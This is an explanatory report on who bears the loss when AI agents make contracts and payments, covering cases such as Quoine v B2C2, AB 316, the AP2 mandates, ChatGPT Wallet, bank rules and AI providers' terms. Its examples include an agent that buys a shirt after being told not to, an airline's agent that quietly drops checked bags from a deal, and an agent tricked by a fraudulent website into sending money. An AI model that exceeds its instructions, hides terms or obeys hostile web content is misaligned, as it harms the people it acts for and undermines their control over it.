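The case carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. It comes from an online small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving no information about how its chatbot worked and relying on contract terms without supplying a copy. Because the claim depended on carelessness, an airline that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors promptly might have a better defence, at least if the customer had no contractual promise to rely on.

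### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

*Quoine v B2C2* deals with a harder problem, which is what a company knows when its software makes a contract without it. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, meaning orders that keep prices available for other traders. B2C2 traded there with its own software. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) sets out what happened in April 2017:

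1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make necessary changes to its market-making program. The program could no longer see outside prices for ether in bitcoin, so it stopped placing new orders in that market.
2. By 19 April, few orders remained. The exchange's software wrongly concluded that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
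3. B2C2's software also had too few market prices to work with. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that it would never stop for lack of data. The market price was about 0.04.
4. The two systems made 13 trades at about 10 bitcoin each. B2C2 sold 309 ether and received 3,092.5 bitcoin.

B2C2's ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price, so B2C2 had gained about 3,080 bitcoin. That was about $3.7 million at the time, when a bitcoin cost roughly $1,200. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's user agreement that made filled orders irreversible.

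Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A court can release someone from a contract if they were mistaken about one of its terms and the other side knew. Singapore courts can also do so if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. If only knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, companies could use software to profit from other people's obvious mistakes without ever losing in court.

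Quoine proposed treating the algorithms as the traders' legal agents, according to the Oxford Law Blogs (2019). The trial judge declined, calling the programs "mere machines" that only carried out their programmers' instructions (quoted in SCL's *Explainable machine learning*). He therefore looked at what Boonen had known and intended when writing the software.

Four of the five appeal judges agreed with this approach but would also count anything that the programmer, or whoever was running the software, learned before the contract was made. Otherwise someone could discover an error, leave the program running and keep the profit. The test was whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and had set out to exploit this.

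The evidence did not show that. Boonen had reduced the fallback price from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running, thought such a trade unlikely, and knew nothing about Quoine's faulty program until afterwards. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about whether the exchange was working properly, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its agreement with B2C2. The court overturned a separate finding of breach of trust, and the amount of damages was still undecided.

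Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a trader in Boonen's position would have thought if told about the actual circumstances. He thought the answer was obvious because Boonen had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that traders had not agreed to obey them however badly they malfunctioned.

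A hypothetical price error shows how much these views differ. Suppose the seller's AI system offers the packaging machine for $20,000 instead of the intended $200,000, and the manufacturer's agent accepts within a second. Under the majority's approach, a court would ask whether the purchasing manager had set up the agent to exploit pricing errors, or had noticed this one in time to stop the sale. If neither is true, the seller may lose $180,000. Under Mance's approach, the seller could probably cancel, because the manager would have recognised the mistake immediately on seeing the price.

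Mance's test gives the more sensible result in this example, and it does not reward a company for keeping its staff ignorant. The majority's test is more predictable, which matters on an exchange where someone may resell the goods a second later. A packaging machine takes weeks to deliver, so there is usually time to undo the sale before anyone else relies on it.

The majority's test is also hard to apply to modern AI systems. Kingsley Napley, a law firm, pointed out that it was easy to find the right programmer in B2C2's case. It would be harder with a team of programmers, or if the software had chosen the price itself. Boonen typed in the number 10, but when a language model negotiates the price of the packaging machine, nobody at the seller types it in, and the people who trained the model know nothing about the machine.

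A court might look instead at the employee who set the AI system's goals and limits, and at any warnings that employee received. UNCITRAL considered a similar rule, based on how a system is designed and the circumstances in which someone puts it into operation, but decided to leave the matter to judges. The trial judge in *Quoine* also expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. If courts treat the employee's knowledge as the company's, the goals and limits the employee set and the warnings they received will become important evidence, even though the company pays.

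### "The AI did it" as a defence

An AI system can cause harm outside any contract, for example by damaging a stranger's property. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Under AB 316, the claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was partly to blame. A seller in California could not defend the figure of 120 by saying that its AI system came up with it alone, but it could still say that the manufacturer's agent left out the carton size.

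This partly answers Matthias's worry that machines that learn would leave nobody to hold responsible. The legislature has barred defendants from using the machine's independence as an excuse. But the claimant may still lose if the claim requires the harm to have been foreseeable and it was not.

British regulators have reached a similar position without a new statute. At a parliamentary event in June 2026, Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said that using AI does not change a business's legal obligations, and that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do. The DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026) reports her remarks and mentions the CMA's practical guidance for businesses. On 30 October, the DRCF's four member regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing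 law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November, they wrote to ministers about what they expect from firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, so a retailer has good reason to prevent its AI agent from misleading shoppers. Consumer law gives the food manufacturer little direct help, because a company buying a machine for its factory is not a consumer.

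The EU has strengthened the position of injured people much more than that of businesses. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. To help claimants prove their case, courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

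The manufacturer could not use the directive to recover its losses on the packaging machine, for several reasons:

- Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, so a company cannot.
- It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Lost production on its own does not count.
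- A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A machine that is merely slow can be perfectly safe.

If a software fault made the machine crush a worker's hand, the worker could claim compensation. The manufacturer would have to rely on its contract or national law to recover the cost of the stoppage.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier for people and companies to sue over AI under national rules that require fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The withdrawal probably made little difference to buyers like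 the manufacturer, since the proposal did not cover contract claims and a system that prepares quotations for machines is unlikely to count as high-risk.

### Making the AI system itself a legal person

Another possibility is to let people sue the AI system. Lord Hodge, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, said in a 2019 lecture that there was "no reason in principle" why the law could not give a computer separate legal personality. Legal Futures' *Let robots own property, Supreme Court justice suggests* reports his point that English law has recognised one-person companies as separate legal persons since 1897, and has even recognised a ruined temple's legal personality under Indian law. McKinney's *Computers could own property, Supreme Court judge says* explains that such a computer could own intellectual property, and that the law could require it to carry insurance.

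The comparison with companies is fair, and it shows that legal personality does not require a mind. But companies can also protect their owners from liability, and an AI system with legal personality could do the same for the business that uses it. Suppose the seller's AI system were a legal person with $30,000 in its account and owed the manufacturer $200,000. The manufacturer would lose $170,000 unless it could also sue the seller. This is Shavell's problem of the defendant who cannot pay, and the seller would have created it deliberately.

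Compulsory insurance could fix this. An insured AI person might even be convenient for victims, who would not have to work out which of several companies was behind an agent. But requiring the deployer to insure the agent could bring the same benefit, and the deployer would still have a reason to supervise it. So far, legal personality for AI seems to solve a problem that attributing the agent's actions to its user already solves in most commercial cases.

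### Who pays for the packaging machine

In the packaging machine case, these rules leave little doubt that a contract exists, that the manufacturer is the buyer and that the seller made the statement about 120 cartons. The parties would dispute what the statement meant and why the machine runs at 90.

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss | What would help to prove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
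| The machine never reached 120 with any carton | The seller | The quotation log and the original speed test |
| It reaches 120 with small cartons, and neither system mentioned size | Could be either company | The contract's wording, and evidence of what each side should have asked |
| The installers made a mistake | The seller, which may then claim from any subcontractor | A technician's inspection |

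If the figure of 120 is a term of the contract, the manufacturer does not usually have to prove that anyone was careless. If it is not a term, the manufacturer may have to sue for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. A court could then expect more caution from a professional buyer than from a grieving passenger. A reasonable buyer might have asked which cartons the seller had tested.

The damages can also depend on the kind of claim. Suppose the manufacturer's agent negotiated a price of $200,000 for a machine that would be worth $215,000 if it packed 120 cartons a minute, as promised, but it packs only 90 and is worth $150,000. Damages for breach of contract are meant to give the buyer what the seller promised, so they start at $65,000, the difference between the two values. Damages for a careless statement are meant to put the buyer where it would have been had the statement not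 been made, so they start at $50,000, the difference between the price and the machine's real value. Lost production could add much more, but contracts often exclude or cap it.

The manufacturer does not have to find a human who decided to quote 120 in any of these scenarios. The law usually identifies a company that has to pay, and seldom requires a person to have made or approved the decision. But Uganda's act requires that a person could have reviewed the terms, some consumers in the EU can ask for human intervention, and financial regulators in some countries impose duties on named senior managers. The parties can also write a requirement for a human signature into their contract, and the model law does not override such a clause. Still, a commercial buyer that wants a named person to be accountable for a purchase generally has to negotiate for that.

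This is good evidence for the view that a liable company can be enough, at least as a description of how commercial law already works. Companies have long made contracts through employees, machines and standard forms without courts asking who thought about each one.

### When the right to be paid is worth little

A company can be legally liable and still never pay, because the manufacturer may be unable to afford a lawsuit, prove its case or collect the money.

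Moffatt won largely because of a screenshot. Without one, it would have been hard to prove what the chatbot had said, since asking it again months later might have produced a different answer, especially after an update. The manufacturer is in a better position because its own agent should have kept the messages. But the seller holds the original speed test and the data behind the quotation. A court can often order a party to hand over such records if they still exist, and lawyers and experts then have to review them.

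Legal costs can make a good claim not worth bringing. Suppose the manufacturer claims $50,000, has a 60% chance of winning, and would spend $40,000 on lawyers and experts. Its average recovery is $30,000, so if each side pays its own costs, suing loses $10,000 on average. If the loser pays both sides' costs, and the seller also spends $40,000, the manufacturer still loses $2,000 on average. The seller can calculate this too, so it has little reason to settle.

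If the manufacturer makes five cents on each carton, the shortfall of 14,400 cartons costs it $720 a shift, or $180,000 over 250 shifts. Including this loss raises the claim to $230,000, which makes it worth bringing at the same odds, unless the contract excludes lost profits. Small claims can also be worth bringing if there is a cheap tribunal. Moffatt needed no lawyer and got the $125 in fees back, although the decision came 15 months after the flights. Claims too large for a small-claims tribunal but too small for a commercial lawsuit are probably the most likely to go unpaid.

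If the seller is in another country, the manufacturer also risks winning in its own courts and then finding that a court where the seller keeps its assets will not enforce the judgment. An arbitration clause helps, because more than 170 countries have joined a convention on enforcing foreign arbitration awards, but arbitration can be expensive too. If the manufacturer can collect only half the time, the average recovery on the $50,000 claim falls from $30,000 to $15,000. An AI agent may also act for a business that the buyer cannot identify. Under the model law, whether the deployer has to reveal its identity depends on other laws.

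Naming a person does not solve most of these problems, because an employee may have no legal duty to pay and is just as hard to pursue abroad. But the right employee can make a lawsuit unnecessary by checking the log and approving a repair or a refund. Moffatt dealt with an Air Canada employee who had seen the screenshot and agreed that it was misleading. If that employee had been able and willing to approve a refund of about $650, Moffatt would have been spared a year of waiting.

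## Who bears the loss when an AI agent spends money

A buyer who can't get a refund from the seller can sometimes recover the money from the card company or bank that handled the payment. This is usually quicker than a lawsuit, but the rules were written for people who choose and pay for things themselves. When an AI agent does both, the rules protect customers fairly well against theft but poorly against the agent's bad choices.

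### How an agent shows that it may pay

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent needs to know whether a customer approved it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide proof of that approval. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in, is taking over the protocol's development.

In AP2, a mandate is a digitally signed record. The signature shows whose key signed the record and reveals any later change to it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A Checkout Mandate covers what the customer is buying and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the amount and the card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either type can be "open", setting conditions for a future purchase, or "closed", approving one particular purchase.

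AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy. The customer reads this on a screen run by ordinary software, not by a language model, and approves it with a fingerprint, for example. This produces the signed open mandates.
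2. The customer goes away. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the tickets and the price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact checkout with its own key.
4. The company that holds the customer's card details compares the payment with the customer's limits and issues a token, which stands in for the card number.
5. The merchant compares the order with the customer's conditions and takes the payment. The merchant and its payment processor send back signed receipts.

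If the customer is present, they see the finished checkout and approve the closed mandates directly. The merchant can also require this when it isn't sure the order matches what the customer wanted.

| Record | Who signs it | What it is evidence of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkout | The merchant | What the merchant offered, and at what price |
| Open mandates | The customer, or the agent's provider on the customer's behalf | The conditions the customer approved |
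| Closed mandates | The customer or provider if the customer is present, otherwise the agent | Permission for this exact purchase |
| Receipts | The merchant and its payment processor | Whether they accepted the order and the payment |

The merchant's signature could be very useful in a dispute. If the seller of the packaging machine had signed a checkout that listed a speed of 120 cartons a minute, the manufacturer could prove what the seller had promised without the kind of screenshot Moffatt needed. The parties could still argue about which cartons the seller meant.

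### What the signatures cannot prove

Software can compare a price of $960 with a limit of $1,000, but "close to the main stage" is harder to check. AP2 lets developers add new types of condition as long as they specify how to check them, so "row 20 or nearer" would work. If the customer wanted to avoid sitting behind a pillar and nobody made that a condition, the merchant and the payment companies have no such condition to check.

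Shlomit Wagman argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that a signature proves what the customer authorised, but can't prove that the agent understood the customer's preferences, acted in the customer's interest or was free of outside incentives. Wagman founded an AI company and is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School.

The signature on a customer's approval can also be weaker evidence than it sounds, because AP2 lets the agent's provider sign with its own key once the customer has approved. The record then proves that the provider vouched for the approval. In a dispute over whether the provider's app showed the customer the right dates, the main evidence comes from the provider, which may have to pay for the mistake.

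Many agents will shop without any of these records. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the customer's account, the provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. This can happen because the agent uses account access the customer granted weeks earlier, and the retailer never sees today's instruction.

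AP2 should prevent this mistake if the retailer requires a Checkout Mandate, since the agent would have no approval to show. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also have a US standards agency work on ways to verify agents' authority. It would not expressly require records that connect the customer's instruction to the retailer's order and the payment.

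Even perfect records would not determine who pays. AP2's mandates and receipts provide evidence for a dispute, but AP2 leaves the rules for deciding it to others.

### Approving each purchase or only the instruction

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), it is the first wallet that requires a security check for every purchase and lets agents pay without seeing the customer's real card details. OpenAI offered it first to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, who can use it through the company's personal agents, called dots.

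The customer adds a card to ChatGPT Wallet once. Before each purchase, they review the items, the total and the card, and approve the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), this approval creates a record of what the customer authorised, and the card network then supplies a token for the payment. Merchants keep control of returns and customer service.

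This is close to AP2's procedure for a customer who is present. OpenAI expects to move towards the other procedure, in which customers approve a spending limit, a category of purchase or a period of time in advance and the agent then makes the purchases. Visa expects a similar shift. In June, its executive Jack Forestell expected agents to ask for human approval for most purchases at first, Fortune (2026) reported. He predicted that after a thousand approvals, "your agent says, 'Do you want me to just not check?'", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

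Wagman thinks that customers should not have to approve every purchase indefinitely, because an agent that needs constant permission is only a faster checkout button. That seems fair for small purchases such as toothpaste. When a customer is spending thousands of dollars, the extra half a minute is worth taking, provided that the screen shows what matters and the customer still reads it after the first few hundred purchases.

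### A $5,000 holiday that nobody wanted

Wagman's example is a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The AI agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is authorised and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, but the family does not get the holiday it asked for.

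Suppose the flights cost $2,400, the hotel $1,900 and putting the bags back $240. The total is $4,540, so a spending limit would not have stopped any of these purchases. How well each of the two kinds of approval would have worked depends on the mistake.

| Mistake | If the family approves each purchase | If the family approves only the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong weekend | They can catch it if the screen shows the dates | Software can catch it if the signed conditions contain the right dates |
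| Distant hotel | They will probably miss it, because a name and a price don't reveal the journey | Software can catch it only if there is a maximum distance |
| No checked bags | They can catch it if the screen lists what the fare excludes | Software can catch it if "bags included" is a condition |

Approving the purchase catches only errors in details that appear on the screen. Approving the instruction covers only the details somebody thought of beforehand, and it can also preserve a mistake. If the family says "the long weekend" and the agent turns this into the wrong dates, a parent might approve the summary too quickly to notice. Every later check will then confirm that the booking is correct, because it matches the dates the parent approved.

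A combination would probably work best. Wagman suggests conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would have made the agent ask about the $2,400 flights, where a mistake is expensive, but let it book a refundable hotel by itself. It also fits the results of Shimizu and colleagues, whose participants agreed most about the importance of being able to undo a purchase.

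### Asking the card company for the money

One of the two reasons a cardholder can usually dispute a payment is that somebody used the card without permission. US law limits a credit card customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. The family gave the agent permission to book a holiday, so they would struggle to argue that the flights were unauthorised.

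The second reason is that the merchant did something wrong, such as sending a defective product or nothing at all. The customer's bank can then take the money back from the merchant's bank, which is called a chargeback. The merchant can fight it with evidence that it supplied what the customer ordered, which is easy to find for the flights and the hotel.

The family's best claim is over the bags. If the airline's agent said the new fare was identical to the old one, the family can argue that the airline misdescribed what it sold. That argument is much weaker if the offer stated plainly that it excluded bags and the family's agent accepted it.

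ChatGPT Wallet does little to change this. It preserves the card's existing protections for eligible disputes with businesses, such as one over a defective item, but the family has no such complaint about its flights. The record of approval may make the family's position worse, because the airline can show that a parent looked at the booking and approved it.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes American Express as the only credit card provider that currently offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The article compares letting an agent use any other card to lending that card to somebody, where you bear the loss from a bad purchase because you authorised it. Much of the article relies on the chief executive of Nametag, who thinks agents should verify identity repeatedly.

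### When the money leaves a US bank account

A federal rule called Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. But if the customer gave a person the card, password or other means of access, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are.

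The official commentary on Regulation E says that a customer who gives a family member or co-worker access bears the entire loss if that person exceeds the customer's instructions. An AI agent is not a person, so a bank would have to say either that the customer made the transfer using a tool or that the customer gave access to the company that runs the agent. Either way, a family that paid for the holiday by debit card would have no claim under the regulation.

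The case is different if a thief takes control of the agent and sends $3,000 to their own account. The customer never gave the thief access, so there is a good argument that the transfer was unauthorised. If it was, a customer who reports a stolen password within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50, and one who reports it later usually loses at most $500. Someone who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose much more, because the limits may not cover later transfers. Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if the customer wrote a PIN on the card.

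The hardest case is probably one in which a fraudulent website tricks an agent into sending $3,000. Nobody stole the password, and the agent had permission to use the account. The bank would say that the customer authorised the agent and has to accept its mistakes, while the customer would say that a thief caused the transfer and no human agreed to it. Regulation E was written on the assumption that the payer is either the customer or another person.

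Companies have less protection than consumers because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. The food manufacturer could not use it if a thief diverted its $200,000 payment for the packaging machine. Under the state laws that usually apply, a bank can treat a thief's payment order as the company's own if the bank acted in good faith and followed a reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. The company can still avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not get in through its staff or systems, but that would be difficult if the thief got in through its AI agent.

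### The same mistakes under UK law

UK law also starts from consent. According to Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 ordinarily bind customers once they have authenticated a payment, for example with a PIN or fingerprint, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket. If the customer did not authorise the payment, the bank must refund it unless it can prove fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

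If a customer gives someone unrestricted access to their card and PIN, the payments that person makes can count as authorised. But Coyle notes that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and banks, often sides with customers when the pattern of payments looks like fraud. A British customer whose agent was hacked therefore has a reasonable chance of a refund, though much may depend on how freely they shared their login.

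The UK also protects people who authorised a payment because a fraudster deceived them. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse consumers for such transfers up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. Coyle sees a gap when the fraudster deceives an AI agent, because the rules depend on whether a human was deceived and took reasonable care. A bank could refuse to reimburse a customer who had no part in the decision, on the grounds that the customer was never deceived.

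How the customer paid affects who goes without the money during a dispute. Credit card companies commonly suspend the disputed amount and stop charging interest on it while they investigate. A customer who paid by bank transfer or debit card has already lost the money and has to ask for it back.

In the holiday example, a British family could also complain to the provider that the agent did a bad job. Coyle expects many such disputes to come under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, whose remedies include repeat performance and a price reduction. If the family pays £20 a month for the agent, a full refund of that fee would cover little of the couple of thousand pounds spent on useless flights, and repeating the search would not make the first tickets refundable. The family would have a stronger claim if the provider had advertised the agent as neutral while designing it to favour airlines that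 paid commission. Coyle suggests this could be misrepresentation, and in rare cases fraud.

### US banks shut agents out

Some large US financial firms restricted AI agents before courts had settled who bears the loss. In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said that outside AI agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Agents could still read balances through connections that the firms authorised. Schwab was blocking Muse, a personal assistant that Meta had launched in September, dozens of times a week.

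Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that the firms gave somewhat different reasons. Citi said it wanted to safeguard customers' accounts and information. JPMorgan warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Bank of America wanted to settle who was ultimately liable for payments that AI authorised, and thought a human should approve money leaving an account. It was also working with agent providers so that customers could trace money an agent had moved.

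In November, several banks settled part of the liability question in their terms. Citi changed its user agreement to make customers responsible for what outside agents do on their behalf (PYMNTS, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). According to a Korean news report, Citi treats everything such an agent does as the customer's own act, even after a hack (송, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, 2026). JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens have also acted, and Wells Fargo's change takes effect on 24 November, according to the same report.

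Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) opens with a notice that the November updates "describe your responsibility when using third-party artificial intelligence" agents. Under a broader clause that does not mention AI, customers accept responsibility for "all funds transfer requests issued in my name, whether or not authorized", provided Citibank acted in good faith and followed the agreement.

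That clause applies only "to the fullest extent permitted by law", and federal law does not let consumers waive their rights under Regulation E. If a thief's transfer through a hacked agent counts as unauthorised, a bank's terms cannot make the consumer pay for it. The clause has more force for business accounts and wire transfers, which mostly fall outside Regulation E. The new terms may still affect consumers, because someone who reads that they are responsible for a hack may never ask for a refund.

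The terms change less than the headlines suggest for an agent's honest mistakes, because the customer would probably have borne the loss anyway under Regulation E's treatment of people who exceed their instructions.

### Liability or deposits?

A less flattering explanation for the October restrictions is that banks make a lot of money from customers who leave cash in accounts that pay almost nothing. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, and Apollo's chief economist warned that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 would earn $10 a year at 0.1% and $400 at 4%. Most people don't bother to move their money for the extra $390, but an agent could do it in seconds.

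Albu reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Banks have told regulators that AI agents could move idle deposits.

JPMorgan is building its own tool to move customers' spare cash, called Smart Cash, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. These tools are weak evidence of the motive for the restrictions, because a firm would prefer software it controls whether it was worried about fraud or wanted to keep the cash. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, which makes the safety concern more credible, but they may also worry about deposits, which banks use to fund loans.

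Transfers between a customer's own accounts would be a better test. If an agent moves $10,000 to a savings account in the same customer's name at another bank, a thief gains little and the customer can easily trace the money, but the first bank loses the deposit. If a bank let agents pay plumbers but blocked these transfers, it would probably be protecting its deposits. The current restrictions cover both kinds of payment, and fraud prevention and deposit protection probably each explain them in part.

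Requiring a person to approve outgoing money with a fingerprint would stop many thieves who had taken over an agent. It would be much less likely to stop the agent from booking flights for the wrong weekend, because a parent who trusts the agent would probably approve them. The approval would also give the bank a record of consent, which makes it harder for the customer to get the money back under the rules in both countries.

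### Where to put the loss

Wagman lists several parties that might bear the loss from a bad purchase: the customer, who may have given an unclear instruction; the provider, whose model may have misunderstood a clear one; the merchant, whose agent may have pushed through a worse deal; the payment firm; and the platform that ranked the offers. No rule currently determines which of them is liable. One possibility is to charge whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

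If agents book flights for the wrong weekend in one of every 100 holiday bookings, and each mistake wastes $2,400, the average loss is $24 per booking.

| Who acts | Precaution | Cost per booking | Average loss prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Spends ten minutes reading the itinerary | $5 | $12 |
| Provider | Has software compare the dates with the family's calendar | $0.10 | $18 |
| Airline | Asks the agent to confirm the dates | $1 | $2 |
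| Bank | Phones the customer before paying | $8 | $6 |

The provider's check is easily the best. Once it is in place, the average remaining loss is $6. Ten minutes of checking by the family would prevent half of that, or $3, at a cost of $5. So the family should stop checking, and the provider should pay for the remaining mistakes. Each booking then costs the provider $6.10, which it will presumably add to its prices.

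If the family bears the loss instead, it can read the itinerary but can't add a calendar check to the provider's software. The average cost is $17 per booking, made up of $5 of the family's time and $12 of remaining losses. The provider might still add the check to protect its reputation, but it has less reason to do so than if it bore the loss.

Who should bear the loss depends on who made the mistake. If a parent typed "June 12" but meant June 19, they could easily have typed the right date, and the provider may have had no way of knowing it was wrong. If providers paid for these mistakes too, they would also face false claims from families that had changed their minds about a holiday. A signed instruction is valuable because it separates the agent's mistakes from the customer's.

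Merchants and banks usually should not bear this kind of loss. An airline that has to refund every traveller whose agent chose badly will want to refuse agents. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers and service providers already ban them. It makes more sense to charge the airline when its own agent hid that the fare did not include bags. The bank sees the amount and payee but not the travel dates, so it can do little about bad bookings. It can more easily stop a hacked agent from sending the family's savings to a stranger, because it can notice that the payment is unusual.

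A bank or card company can still choose to cover mistakes that it cannot prevent and spread the cost over its customers. If one agent purchase in 1,000 led to a $200 refund, refunds would cost an average of $0.20 per purchase. American Express may find this cost worthwhile if the coverage attracts enough customers.

Working out who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost would be impractical in every dispute. An expert might charge $3,000 to study the agent's logs, which would be more than the price of the flights. The rule needs to depend on facts that are easy to check, and the card industry offers a good precedent.

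### The chip card precedent

Criminals used to copy the magnetic stripe on a payment card and buy things in shops with the counterfeit. Chips made this much harder, but only if the bank issued a chip card and the shop had a terminal that could read it. In the US, the bank that issued the card usually paid for counterfeit fraud in shops, so a shop had little reason to buy a new terminal.

The major card networks changed this in October 2015. Under the new rule, as Wagman puts it, the party that had not adopted the technology bore the loss. If a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card in a shop that could not read chips, the loss generally fell on the shop's side. If both sides had adopted chips, the bank usually remained liable. A shop with $1,000 of counterfeit fraud a year now had a reason to spend $300 on a terminal, and nobody had to investigate whether the cashier had been careless.

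A similar rule for agents could depend on the signed records:

- A merchant that accepts an agent's order without checking for a mandate pays if the customer never approved the purchase.
- A provider pays if its agent breaks a condition that the customer signed.
- A customer who signed for the wrong dates, after the provider displayed them clearly, pays for the flights.

These rules would settle the case of the unwanted shirt and perhaps the wrong weekend, but not the hotel, because the family never signed anything about the distance to the beach. Chips addressed counterfeiting, and a card is either counterfeit or genuine, whereas people can disagree about whether a hotel is a bad choice. A liability shift would therefore work best for broken instructions and leave matters of judgement to refund promises and competition between providers.

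Wagman doubts that the companies writing the technical standards will also write good liability rules, since each would prefer somebody else to pay. The chip rule is a partial counterexample, because private card networks imposed it on banks and shops that needed access to their systems. The networks have some of the same power over AI providers, because ChatGPT Wallet depends on tokens from American Express, Mastercard and Visa. They could require providers to accept responsibility for broken conditions in return for those tokens, but they have little reason to do so while customers approve every purchase and bear most of the losses from agents' mistakes.

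## What contracts, warranties and insurance cover

A company that has to pay for the packaging machine's failure may be able to pass part of the loss on to its software supplier or to an insurer. But AI providers accept very little of that loss in their standard terms, and some insurers have started to exclude AI.

### What an AI provider promises

Suppose the seller built its quotation system on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the model produced the figure of 120 cartons a minute without any basis. The seller would be unlikely to recover its loss under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* or OpenAI's Services Agreement.

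| Clause | What it does | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty | Promises something about the product | Nothing about the quality of outputs | The service will broadly match its documentation |
| Disclaimer | Rules out any other promise | Service and outputs come "as is" | Service comes "as is" apart from that warranty |
| Duty to review | Makes the customer check outputs | Customer evaluates them, "including where human review is appropriate" | Customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" |
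| Indemnity | Promises to pay if outsiders sue the customer | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only |
| Cap | Limits what either side can recover | 12 months' fees, and no lost profits or production | 12 months' fees, and no lost profits |

The OpenAI column describes the May 2025 terms. The January 2026 terms keep the cap and the exclusion of lost profits, according to ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such terms. Neither company's cap applies to its indemnity, and OpenAI's cap also does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

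OpenAI promises in its warranty that the service will work as its manual describes, but it does not promise accurate outputs. The warranty would therefore not help a customer if the service worked as described but the model got a number wrong.

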